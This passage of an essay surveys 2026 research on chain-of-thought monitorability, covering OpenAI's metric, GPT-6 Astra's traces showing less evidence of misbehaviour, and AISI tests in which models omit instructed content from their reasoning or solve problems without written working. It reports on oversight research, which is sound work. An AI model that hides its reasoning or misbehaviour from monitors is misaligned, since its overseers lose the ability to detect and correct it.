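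The comparison with iterated learning fails in one important respect, which is the amount of data the learner sees. People in the experiments had to remember a language from about 14 examples, so irregular features were likely to disappear. A new model can learn from a vast number of its predecessor's traces and reproduce even arbitrary habits accurately. The pressure to make a language easier to learn should therefore be much weaker, and an old model's quirks can survive even if they are neither simple nor useful. A developer who used only a small sample of old traces would probably lose the rare quirks but keep the common ones.

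### Traces in late 2026

During 2026, the traces of frontier models changed as much in what they contain as in how they use words. OpenAI tracks this through monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a model's misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) measured it by multiplying the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. At that time, reinforcement learning had not materially reduced the score.

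OpenAI was still fairly optimistic about monitoring reasoning traces in March 2026, when it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By September the measurements had worsened. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), reports that Astra's traces contained less evidence of its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. According to Axios, OpenAI said it did not intend Astra to write out its reasoning less often. The published excerpts of Astra's reasoning are mostly in ordinary English, so strange vocabulary is unlikely to be the main reason for the decline.

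In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for causes of changes in monitorability by measuring how well models at different stages of development solve problems without writing a trace and how well they control what their traces contain. Base models that predict text better are also better at solving problems without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect substitutes for measuring monitorability directly, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they improve.

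The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), without written working GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

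AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their traces. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the test doesn't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use. It also doesn't show whether they use words with private meanings, since a trace can omit something important while using every word in its ordinary sense.

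Astra's result without written working also makes private shorthand less valuable, because a model that can skip the working has no terms to shorten. Shorthand could then save tokens only on problems the model can't solve without writing, and those are also the problems where a misread label is most likely to lead to a wrong answer.
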